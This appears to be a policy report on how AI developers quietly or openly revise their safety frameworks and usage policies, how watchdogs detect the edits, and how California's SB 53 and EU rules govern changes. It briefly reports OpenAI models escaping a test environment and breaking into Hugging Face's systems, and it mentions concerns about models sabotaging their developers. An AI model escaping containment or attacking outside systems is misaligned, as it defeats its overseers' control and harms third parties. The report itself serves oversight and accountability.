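A second route involves even less disclosure. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses any release, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without triggering the three conditions, and OpenAI does not promise to disclose how much this factor counted.

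### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Version 2 of Anthropic's RSP sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2, which narrowed the range of attackers the standard had to stop. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, a footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard to it.

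This edit loosened the policy, and Anthropic logged it. It posted a dated notice on its RSP page, where it described the change as a "minor revision", linked a redline, and pointed to a fuller explanation in the policy's changelog. Anyone who checked the page could see what had changed. OpenAI disclosed much less when it removed its ban on military use.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized the edit on X and LessWrong soon after the launch. He was glad to see the new protections but objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the standard shortly before it had to meet it, which is not how a safety policy should work.

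He also doubted that the change was minor. He read the new text as excluding any employee with access to systems that process model weights, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals outside the company often hack an employee and use that person's access, so a company that is weak against its own staff may also be weak against outsiders.

Anthropic defended the edit in the changelog by addressing the two dangers that called for ASL-3. The first was a model that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on everything than through theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. The second was a model that could do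 the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic worried mainly that such a model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

Greenblatt disagreed on both points, arguing that someone might steal a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that the weights could then spread widely. A stolen model that can do AI research could also speed up a less careful developer. The first objection is strong, because a public leak would create the situation Anthropic described, in which many people have an unguarded model. Anthropic's argument holds only if a thief is likely to keep the weights private.

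Anthropic has not explained the timing, and did not say in either notice whether its security would have met the earlier wording. If it would not have, the company had to delay Claude Opus 4, break its policy or change the policy. A more innocent explanation is that staff may have reread the standard closely because they were about to apply it, and noticed threats they had never meant to include. The dates fit both explanations. A 30-day wait beginning on May 14 would have kept the old footnote in force until June 13, three weeks after the launch. One reply to Greenblatt proposed a public comment period for such changes.

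Anthropic had previously loosened its rules after finding them awkward. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days past a three-month deadline. The new policy it released at the same time extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one led to rushed work. In that case Anthropic told readers that the missed deadline and the new rule were connected.

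Anthropic was less forthcoming about version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025. It had previously committed to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was dropping this commitment because thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. On the web page, it mentioned only the replacement, a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Both accounts are accurate, but someone who read only the web page would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped the earlier commitment.

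### Version 3.0 and the commitment to pause

The original RSP centered on Anthropic's promise to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic announced the rewrite and published its reasoning in a separate post. The policy itself also states the change plainly. It now distinguishes the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second set on its own.

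Anthropic described this as a collective action problem. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on all developers. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

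Version 3.0, which Anthropic announced, loosened the policy's central promise but added reporting obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall judgment of how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks. In some cases, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must read a nearly unredacted copy and publish comments. Anthropic will also publicly grade its progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, although it says these are not "hard commitments".

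An appendix still contains a conditional duty to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has robust safety measures and that its own fall short of theirs.

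Uncertainty about competitors leaves OpenAI's safeguards in place but does not oblige Anthropic to delay. OpenAI's requirements stand unless it can confirm that a competitor has been careless. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has good evidence that its competitors are behind or are being careful, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

Anthropic could have kept the old commitment and added an exit like OpenAI's, to use if a careless rival appeared. That would have addressed the problem Anthropic described without giving up the promise in advance. However, it may be impossible to confirm what rivals are doing until it is too late for a pause to matter.

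Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Their reliance differs from that of a customer who builds a product on Claude. They may have chosen where to work or whom to support partly because of the pause commitment, and a redline would not undo those choices. Mowshowitz still expected the new policy to have some influence on Anthropic's actions, but saw flexibility as its fundamental design principle. Legislators had also relied on the frameworks, which GovAI notes served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

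On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released an open statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers included winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes. The main charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The statement is good evidence that the decision damaged Anthropic's reputation with some experts, but it is hard to say how many signed because of it, since the main charge was broader.

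On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company did this even though it had given up its promise to hold models back. Its old policy set out when it must pause, whereas version 3 mostly lets the company choose when to start and stop.

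### Later versions

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. It logged every change, and none came with advance notice. (The RSP requires Anthropic only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.)

Version 3.1, on April 2, arose from outside feedback that version 3.0 had unclear wording in its threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning. That bar is harder to reach, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress, so the edit loosened the policy for anyone who had read it the other way. Anthropic said on its web page that the edit did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some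 substantive changes".

The episode is also a small piece of evidence that outsiders' comments can improve a policy. Readers found an ambiguity in a text that Anthropic's leadership and board had already approved, and the company fixed it within six weeks. Readers might have found it sooner if Anthropic had held a comment period before February 24.

Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In the log entry for version 3.3, Anthropic explains only that the new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons would "better track the threat model of concern", so readers need the redline to tell whether the threshold is easier or harder to cross.

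The July 8 update, version 3.4, both loosened and tightened the policy. Anthropic narrowed the research threshold again, so that a model does not cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic also stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, but it must now tell the public whenever it redacts part of a report. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed the changes since the previous assessment a second time.

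OpenAI's framework became outdated. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

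OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the planned change as a rewrite. OpenAI's post was a kind of advance notice, since the company told the public that the policy would change and roughly why. The post came close to the notice that opens an agency rulemaking, which need not include a draft. But OpenAI set no date for the new version and did not invite public comments, though it said it intended to involve external organizations.

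Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to cross the Critical threshold. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release "under our Preparedness Framework". The post uses the 2025 thresholds and mentions no amended version. The post itself sets out the protections for a Critical model, including training to refuse harmful cyber requests, limited access to the most advanced abilities, and monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days before the post.

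OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise to specify safeguards first by publishing the new requirements in a post explaining why a model was ready for release. Critics can reply that such a post is a poor substitute for a standard set before the company knew the results. Either way, OpenAI published the requirements without editing its framework, so a notice duty covering only edits would not have applied.

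The unlisted change to the cyber threshold may have affected OpenAI's finding, which relied partly on flaws that Astra discovered in a well-defended browser and operating system. The 2023 wording called for exploits across all software projects, and this evidence might not have met that criterion. However, both versions also cover a model that can carry out novel attacks on its own.

In its September 28 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It offered early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

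## How outsiders find unannounced edits

Steven Adler could complain that OpenAI's new framework lacked an earlier promise on fine-tuned models because OpenAI had published the 2023 framework and the new one as separate documents, which he could compare. A usage policy or a list of principles is usually a web page, and when a company rewrites the page, the old wording can disappear from its site. To find the edit, an outsider then needs a saved copy to compare with the new page, and has to recognize that the difference matters.

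### Saved copies and comparisons

The simplest tool is a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a free public library of saved web pages. It holds dated copies of many policy pages, so a reader who suspects an edit can look up the earlier wording. Two copies with different wording show that the text changed between their dates, but they show the exact day only if the archive saved the page often. The archive also helps only readers who already have a reason to look.

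Outsiders can find unannounced edits with a program that downloads a page on a schedule and stores a new version whenever the text changes. *Terms of Service Tracker* (eric-mc2) describes one developer's system, which scrapes policy pages, computes the differences and rates how significant each one is. Rating them is the hard part, because an important change can be a few words within a larger rewrite. When OpenAI rewrote a policy page in January 2024, the most important change was the removal of three words, "military and warfare".

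A redline from the company makes all of this easier, but someone still has to read and understand it. Former employees are good at understanding redlines because they know which promises affected the company's work. Comparing texts can't reveal why the company made an edit, but reporters can ask. OpenAI gave The Intercept its national security reason six days after the edit.

All these methods depend on the text, so they miss a company that changes its practice and leaves the page alone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, AI Watchman, that monitors the models instead. It tracks over time which of more than 400 social issues a model refuses to write about. Tests on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool and the Chinese model DeepSeek found evidence that it can detect policy changes the companies never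 announced. A shift in refusals could also be a side effect of retraining, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a decision. The method also works only on models that outsiders can use, so researchers could not have run it on the versions OpenAI and Google supply to classified Pentagon networks.

### The monitors

Few people do this work regularly, and some of them have stopped.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a dashboard called Watchtower. It covers both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 essay in the project's newsletter. The project had earlier checked whether the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had kept them, and reported that companies had fallen short (The Midas Project, 2025).

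Several of the cases on Watchtower involve no edit. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

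However, when OpenAI published the framework ten months earlier, a footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had raised the same doubt about whether long-range autonomy was also required. So an outsider had at least thought OpenAI's reading possible before OpenAI needed it. With a comment period, someone might have raised the question early enough for OpenAI to settle it before it had a model to release.

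The Midas Project also questions companies directly. In the same month, Google upgraded Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, more than doubling Gemini 3 Pro's score on a hard reasoning test. The project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that users had been running an unannounced model for those seven days. This is plausible, though Google had not confirmed it.

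This sort of scrutiny can draw legal demands from the companies. OpenAI sent several subpoenas to nonprofit critics, including one to Tyler Johnston, director of the Midas Project. Johnston discussed it in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an organization that works on risks from advanced technology.

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch alone, and its newsletter published the comparison of OpenAI's two frameworks. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *AI Lab Watch*, lists 20 issues, the latest from September 2025. The directory still labeled the newsletter active nine months later, but a monitor that has published nothing for that long is unlikely to catch new edits.

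Open Terms Archive works on a larger scale and relies less on human judgment. A contributor enters a document's address and marks which part of the page holds the text. The software then downloads it several times a day and records any change. The archive's first collection on AI began as a project of the law school clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, to see how AI services adapted to draft laws. Volunteers later took it over. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* reports that the collection ended with 141 documents from 48 services, tracked from September 26, 2023 until December 1, 2025.

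Its successor, which started on November 11, 2025, checks twice a day but follows only 56 documents from 12 services, according to Open Terms Archive. It covers fewer companies than the earlier collection but more documents from each, about five instead of three. It collects the terms that apply in the European Union, from a server in Germany, so it could miss an edit that a company made only for American customers.

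Researchers can also download older records in bulk. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI — November 25, 2024 dataset* (2024) contains every version of 19 AI providers' contractual documents that was online between October 16, 2023 and November 20, 2024. The academic Platform Governance Archive uses the same software and covers 116 documents, but Open Terms Archive's *Collections* describes the archive's subject as the major social media services. Projects that track contracts are also unlikely to include a safety framework or a page of principles, so their robots might never have visited the page from which Google deleted its weapons pledge.

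### How long discovery took

The table gives the best-documented edits that companies made silently or only logged. The third column gives the date of the earliest prominent report of each edit. Someone may have posted about an edit sooner to a smaller audience, so each gap is the longest the edit could have gone unreported.

| Edit | Date of edit | First public report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
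| OpenAI drops its ban on military uses | January 10, 2024 | January 12, 2024, The Intercept | 2 |
| Google drops its list of AI uses it would not pursue | February 4, 2025 | February 4, 2025, Bloomberg | 0 |
| Anthropic removes its 2023 White House commitments from its website | Not established | By March 6, 2025, crediting the Midas Project | Unknown |
| OpenAI narrows its promise to test fine-tuned models | April 15, 2025 | By April 16, 2025, Steven Adler on X | 1 at most |
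| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (logged) | May 14, 2025 | May 23, 2025, Ryan Greenblatt on X | 9 |

The longest known gap between an edit and outsiders pointing it out was for the one edit that the company had logged. Greenblatt's criticism came the day after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, and the launch probably led people to read the policy. A changelog makes an edit easy to find, but only for people who check it.

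The other short gaps were largely due to publicity. Google published a blog post on the day of its edit, which gave reporters a reason to open the page. OpenAI's new framework was news in itself, and several specialists compared it with the old one. OpenAI's 2024 edit is the only one in the table in which a reporter found a deletion within days with little prompting from the company.

The third row is a smaller case. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including security tests of AI systems before release and investment in cybersecurity. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported, citing the Midas Project, that Anthropic had deleted these commitments from its site. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company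 still intended to honor them, which is the closest thing to a confirmation of the deletion.

If Clark was right, Anthropic removed a description of its promises but kept the promises. Even so, outsiders find it harder to hold a company to commitments it no longer displays. Anthropic now keeps an overview of its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, with an archived copy for each half-year since the start of 2025. That is an improvement, but the page has no list of changes. A reader who compares two copies could learn that a commitment had been removed, but not in which month or why.

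### The edits nobody found

The table includes only edits that someone has found. Edits that take years to discover may still be missing, so the table favors short gaps, and its last column is not a reliable guide to the usual time to discovery. The table also favors well-known companies and subjects that make headlines. A deleted reference to warfare, for example, is easy to recognize and report. Critics search mainly for edits that loosen a policy, so silent edits that tighten one are probably underrepresented.

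Even careful readers may miss edits. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman caught the weaker promises on audits and fine-tuned models, but didn't mention the looser schedule for tests during training or the changed Critical threshold for cyberattacks. He may have noticed both and thought them too minor to include. But he was a specialist comparing two versions of a document he knew had changed, and outsiders are likely to miss more on pages they have no reason to reread.

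Open Terms Archive's records could help estimate how much more, because its robots save every version whether or not anyone finds it interesting. A researcher could go through the 19 providers' documents for those thirteen months, count the substantive changes, and check how many were reported at the time. The result would cover contracts and similar terms but not safety frameworks. It would still be a much better guide than a list of scandals.

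The researcher would have to decide which changes count, which is harder than it sounds. Journalists had the full text of Anthropic's October 2026 usage policy and an announcement, and still described it differently. On the day of publication, Shanklin's Engadget article *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reported that the company was tightening its election policy ahead of the US midterms, though the new text took effect on November 12, nine days after the vote. The same day, Rijo led with the end of the blanket ban on personalized vote targeting, which sounds like a loosening. Both can be right, since a company can add rules against deceiving voters in the same edit that lets campaigns target them.

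Accounts also differed on the list of high-risk uses. Southern (2026), in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, reported that "automated publishing" had been removed, while Rijo said that journalism had. They appear to be describing the same deletion. It matters to anyone worried about spam if the item mainly covered websites that publish machine-written text without review. But if the item mainly covered newsrooms that already employ editors, Anthropic may only have been removing a rule that did little. Comparing versions of the policy cannot show which of these Anthropic intended.

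A company could settle this by publishing a changelog that says, for each rule removed, whether it now permits the use, covers it elsewhere or considers the rule redundant. Anthropic has done this on a small scale for its own safety goals. In April 2026 it reported that it had finished an internal study of its data retention, and promised that within six weeks of March 29 it would either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not. On May 5, five days before the deadline, Anthropic logged that it had removed the item, which let outsiders see the change and its date. It also explained that it had decided against a new goal because it had begun a larger project on how it retains data for certain future models.

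Stated reasons for an edit can be incomplete, as OpenAI's were in January 2024, so a change log also needs a redline that lets readers check whether the explanation covers everything that changed.

### Discovery and time

For the edits with known gaps, a duty to disclose changes on the day would have told the public at most nine days sooner, while a month's notice would have given people 30 days in which the old text still applied. The main benefit of notice for these edits would therefore be extra time. For an edit that nobody has found, the main benefit would be learning that it exists, because a waiting period doesn't help people who don't know it has begun. We can't say which benefit matters more overall without an estimate of how many edits remain undiscovered.

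Longer notice also helps busy readers find changes. Anthropic openly announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but its dispute with the Pentagon dominated the coverage that week. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* described the dropped promise to pause as "buried among the news". A 30-day notice period would have given readers time to find the change after that week's headlines had passed.

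In a rare case, outsiders found troubling language in a Meta policy before it took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), which draws on The Verge and Nieman Lab, says that new terms for Meta's business customers were due to apply from October 30. On October 15, Nieman Lab reported that legal experts read the terms as permission to scrape news publishers' sites and train AI on the content. Meta removed the key sentence two days later.

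Meta said that the crawling terms had only ever covered its advertising and business products. If so, it dropped wording it did not need, and it avoided an embarrassing misreading because the wording was found early. OpenAI wanted room to work with the Pentagon when it deleted its military ban, so it would have had a stronger reason to keep its change despite complaints.

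## What the law and the companies' own rules require when a policy changes

Outsiders found most of the known edits through news coverage, inside knowledge or close comparison of two documents. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to disclose some changes. New York, Illinois and the European Union have related rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI have their own rules on when they will publish changes. These rules cover different documents and have different enforcers. Under the California, EU, Anthropic and OpenAI rules, a company can still act on a change as soon as it adopts it.

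### California's 30 days

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it.

The statute defines a framework as a company's documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

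The duty to comply is a big step, because a company that broke its safety framework used to risk little more than its reputation. The rules on amendments are looser. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A company that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification "within 30 days" of the change, so it doesn't have to give advance notice.

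Anthropic's footnote on insiders shows what this timing allows. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Suppose SB 53 had been in force, and Anthropic's RSP had been its legal framework. Anthropic could have adopted the footnote on May 14, launched the model the same day, and waited until June 13 to publish the new text and its reasons. The duty to comply would not have stopped the launch, because the framework that Anthropic had to comply with would already have been the new one. (In reality Anthropic logged the change on May 14.)

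With notice given on May 14, the 30-day rule would have let Anthropic rely on the new footnote starting June 13. SB 53 would have required it to tell the public about the footnote by that same day.

A court would probably allow a company to follow a changed framework for up to 30 days before publishing it. SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a modification they have already made, which would make little sense if the modification had no effect until publication. A prosecutor could still argue that a company must obey the framework on its website until it posts a new one. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, and a page that still displays an abandoned rule closely resembles one.

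### What counts as a material change

SB 53 doesn't define a material modification to a framework, so the company makes the first judgment about whether an edit is material. Companies can describe loosening edits in mild terms. In its changelog for October 2024, under the heading "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", Anthropic says it removed a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against "scaled attacks and distillation attacks". (Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs.) Anthropic explained that these models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. But dropping a commitment is more than a clarification, and a company that thought of it as one might conclude that it had nothing to justify.

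SB 53 doesn't require a redline or a list of changes. A company that changed ten rules would have to publish the whole new document and a justification, but readers might still have to find some of the changes themselves. OpenAI's 2025 change log left out several changes, including a narrower promise on testing fine-tuned models. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to justify that change if it was material, but the state would have had to notice that the justification was missing before it could enforce the requirement.

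Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Another provision could make advance notice enforceable without a new law. A framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, and the company must comply with its framework. If OpenAI wrote a 30-day notice period into its legal framework, California could fine it for changing the framework without that notice. OpenAI could later delete the notice period, but it would have to give 30 days' notice of the deletion. The law doesn't encourage companies to adopt such a clause, and a company that did would risk fines its rivals don't face.

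### Penalties and whistleblowers

A violation can cost a company up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The statute doesn't void a change that a company discloses late, whereas a federal court can set aside an agency rule issued without the required procedure.

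SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks because they reported a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to offer those employees an anonymous internal channel. An employee could report a change that the company had adopted internally but never posted, which outside monitors could not find by comparing web pages. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymized information about these disclosures, which may give some evidence of whether employees make them.

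### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The best-documented accusation under SB 53 involves a disagreement over how to read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February, about six weeks after the law took effect, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, and therefore the law. The accusation concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without the misalignment safeguards that the framework ties to a High rating for cybersecurity.

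OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to cover only models that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He complained that OpenAI had not admitted departing from its plan or updated the plan beforehand.

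Calvin's complaint shows how easily a company can avoid this kind of trouble. OpenAI could have edited its framework on the morning of the launch so that the safeguards applied only to models with both abilities. The Midas Project would then have had little basis for saying that OpenAI broke the framework, and OpenAI would have had until early March to publish the edit and a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law sets such a low floor. By his account, a company can pick any safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

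OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Without a finding from the attorney general or a court, the episode is only weak evidence that OpenAI broke the law, but it suggests that an unclear sentence can create legal risk.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most of the statute's definitions of a "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to require developers to monitor models in training for serious incidents and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The changes Constantin describes would not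 change the 30 days that companies have to disclose a modified framework.

### A legal document beside the voluntary one

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have two safety documents, one for regulators and one of their own design. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is dated December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. When announcing it, Anthropic said it would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, and describes it as its legal framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under EU rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework continues separately and includes practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements".

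Companies have good reasons to keep their own policy separate from the document the law requires. Regulators ask for topics and definitions that a company might not choose. Under SB 53, catastrophic risk begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries, but Anthropic's RSP uses the phrase for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures rather than cover every legal obligation in it. A company may also promise more in a document if the state can't fine it for breaking those promises.

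The legal duty may not cover the text that critics care about. The edit that drew the strongest reaction in 2026 came in February, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause from the RSP. If the RSP is not Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish or justify the change. Anthropic did both anyway, on the day the new version took effect.

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex assumed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February 2026. The rule at issue, which ties High cyber ability to safeguards against misalignment, has no equivalent in the governance framework that OpenAI published three months later. In the newer document, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that depend on a model's capabilities, and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. If the same dispute arose today,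 the accusation that OpenAI broke the law would be much weaker. The timing doesn't establish a motive, since OpenAI also had EU requirements to meet and announced the document openly.

A company may not be able to choose which of its documents the law covers. The definition in SB 53 fits both the RSP and the Preparedness Framework well, because both are documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature noted that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so it plainly had the existing documents in mind. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited its RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalize. OpenAI says in the governance framework that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment.

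The companies have a reasonable answer. The statute requires "a" framework that addresses ten listed subjects, and each company has identified the document it wrote for that purpose. The law doesn't forbid a company from publishing other, less binding safety policies. A court might also hesitate to punish a company for promising more than the law requires. Until a court rules on the question, outsiders should assume that the duty to disclose changes covers only the compliance documents.

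A separate clause of SB 53 goes further and bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document. A company that stopped following a promise in its voluntary policy but left the promise on its website could face a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The company could fix the problem by editing the page, so the clause encourages companies to keep their policies accurate but doesn't discourage them from loosening those policies.

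### Usage policies and government contracts

SB 53 has almost no effect on usage policies, which set out what customers may do. It does require a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a report that includes "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A company that deleted a ban between releases would have to list its remaining restrictions at the next one, but it wouldn't have to disclose the deletion.

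The law is even less useful for military work, where much of the dispute over OpenAI's and Google's policies began. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. So if a classified contract required something incompatible with the company's published framework, the contract could prevail.

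### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have followed California, Illinois with S.B. 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows larger fines than SB 53, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring it closer to California's law. A state that copied California's clause on modifications would also let a company make a change first and take up to 30 days to explain it.

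The purpose of these laws helps explain why they contain so few rules on how companies amend their policies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma: lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. To use this evidence in writing better laws later, legislators need a company's framework to be accurate and current more than they need it to be stable. Disclosing each change still helps, because it records which commitments companies abandon and why.

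EU regulators may learn of changes sooner than the public in California does. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to keep a framework for managing severe risks. Whenever a signatory updates its framework, it must add a changelog saying how and why, with a version number and date. It must also give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

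The Code requires a signatory to publish only a summary of its framework, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials could therefore ask about a loosening edit within a week, even if the revised public summary doesn't mention it. The Code doesn't require a company to keep following the old version while the AI Office reads the new one.

### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

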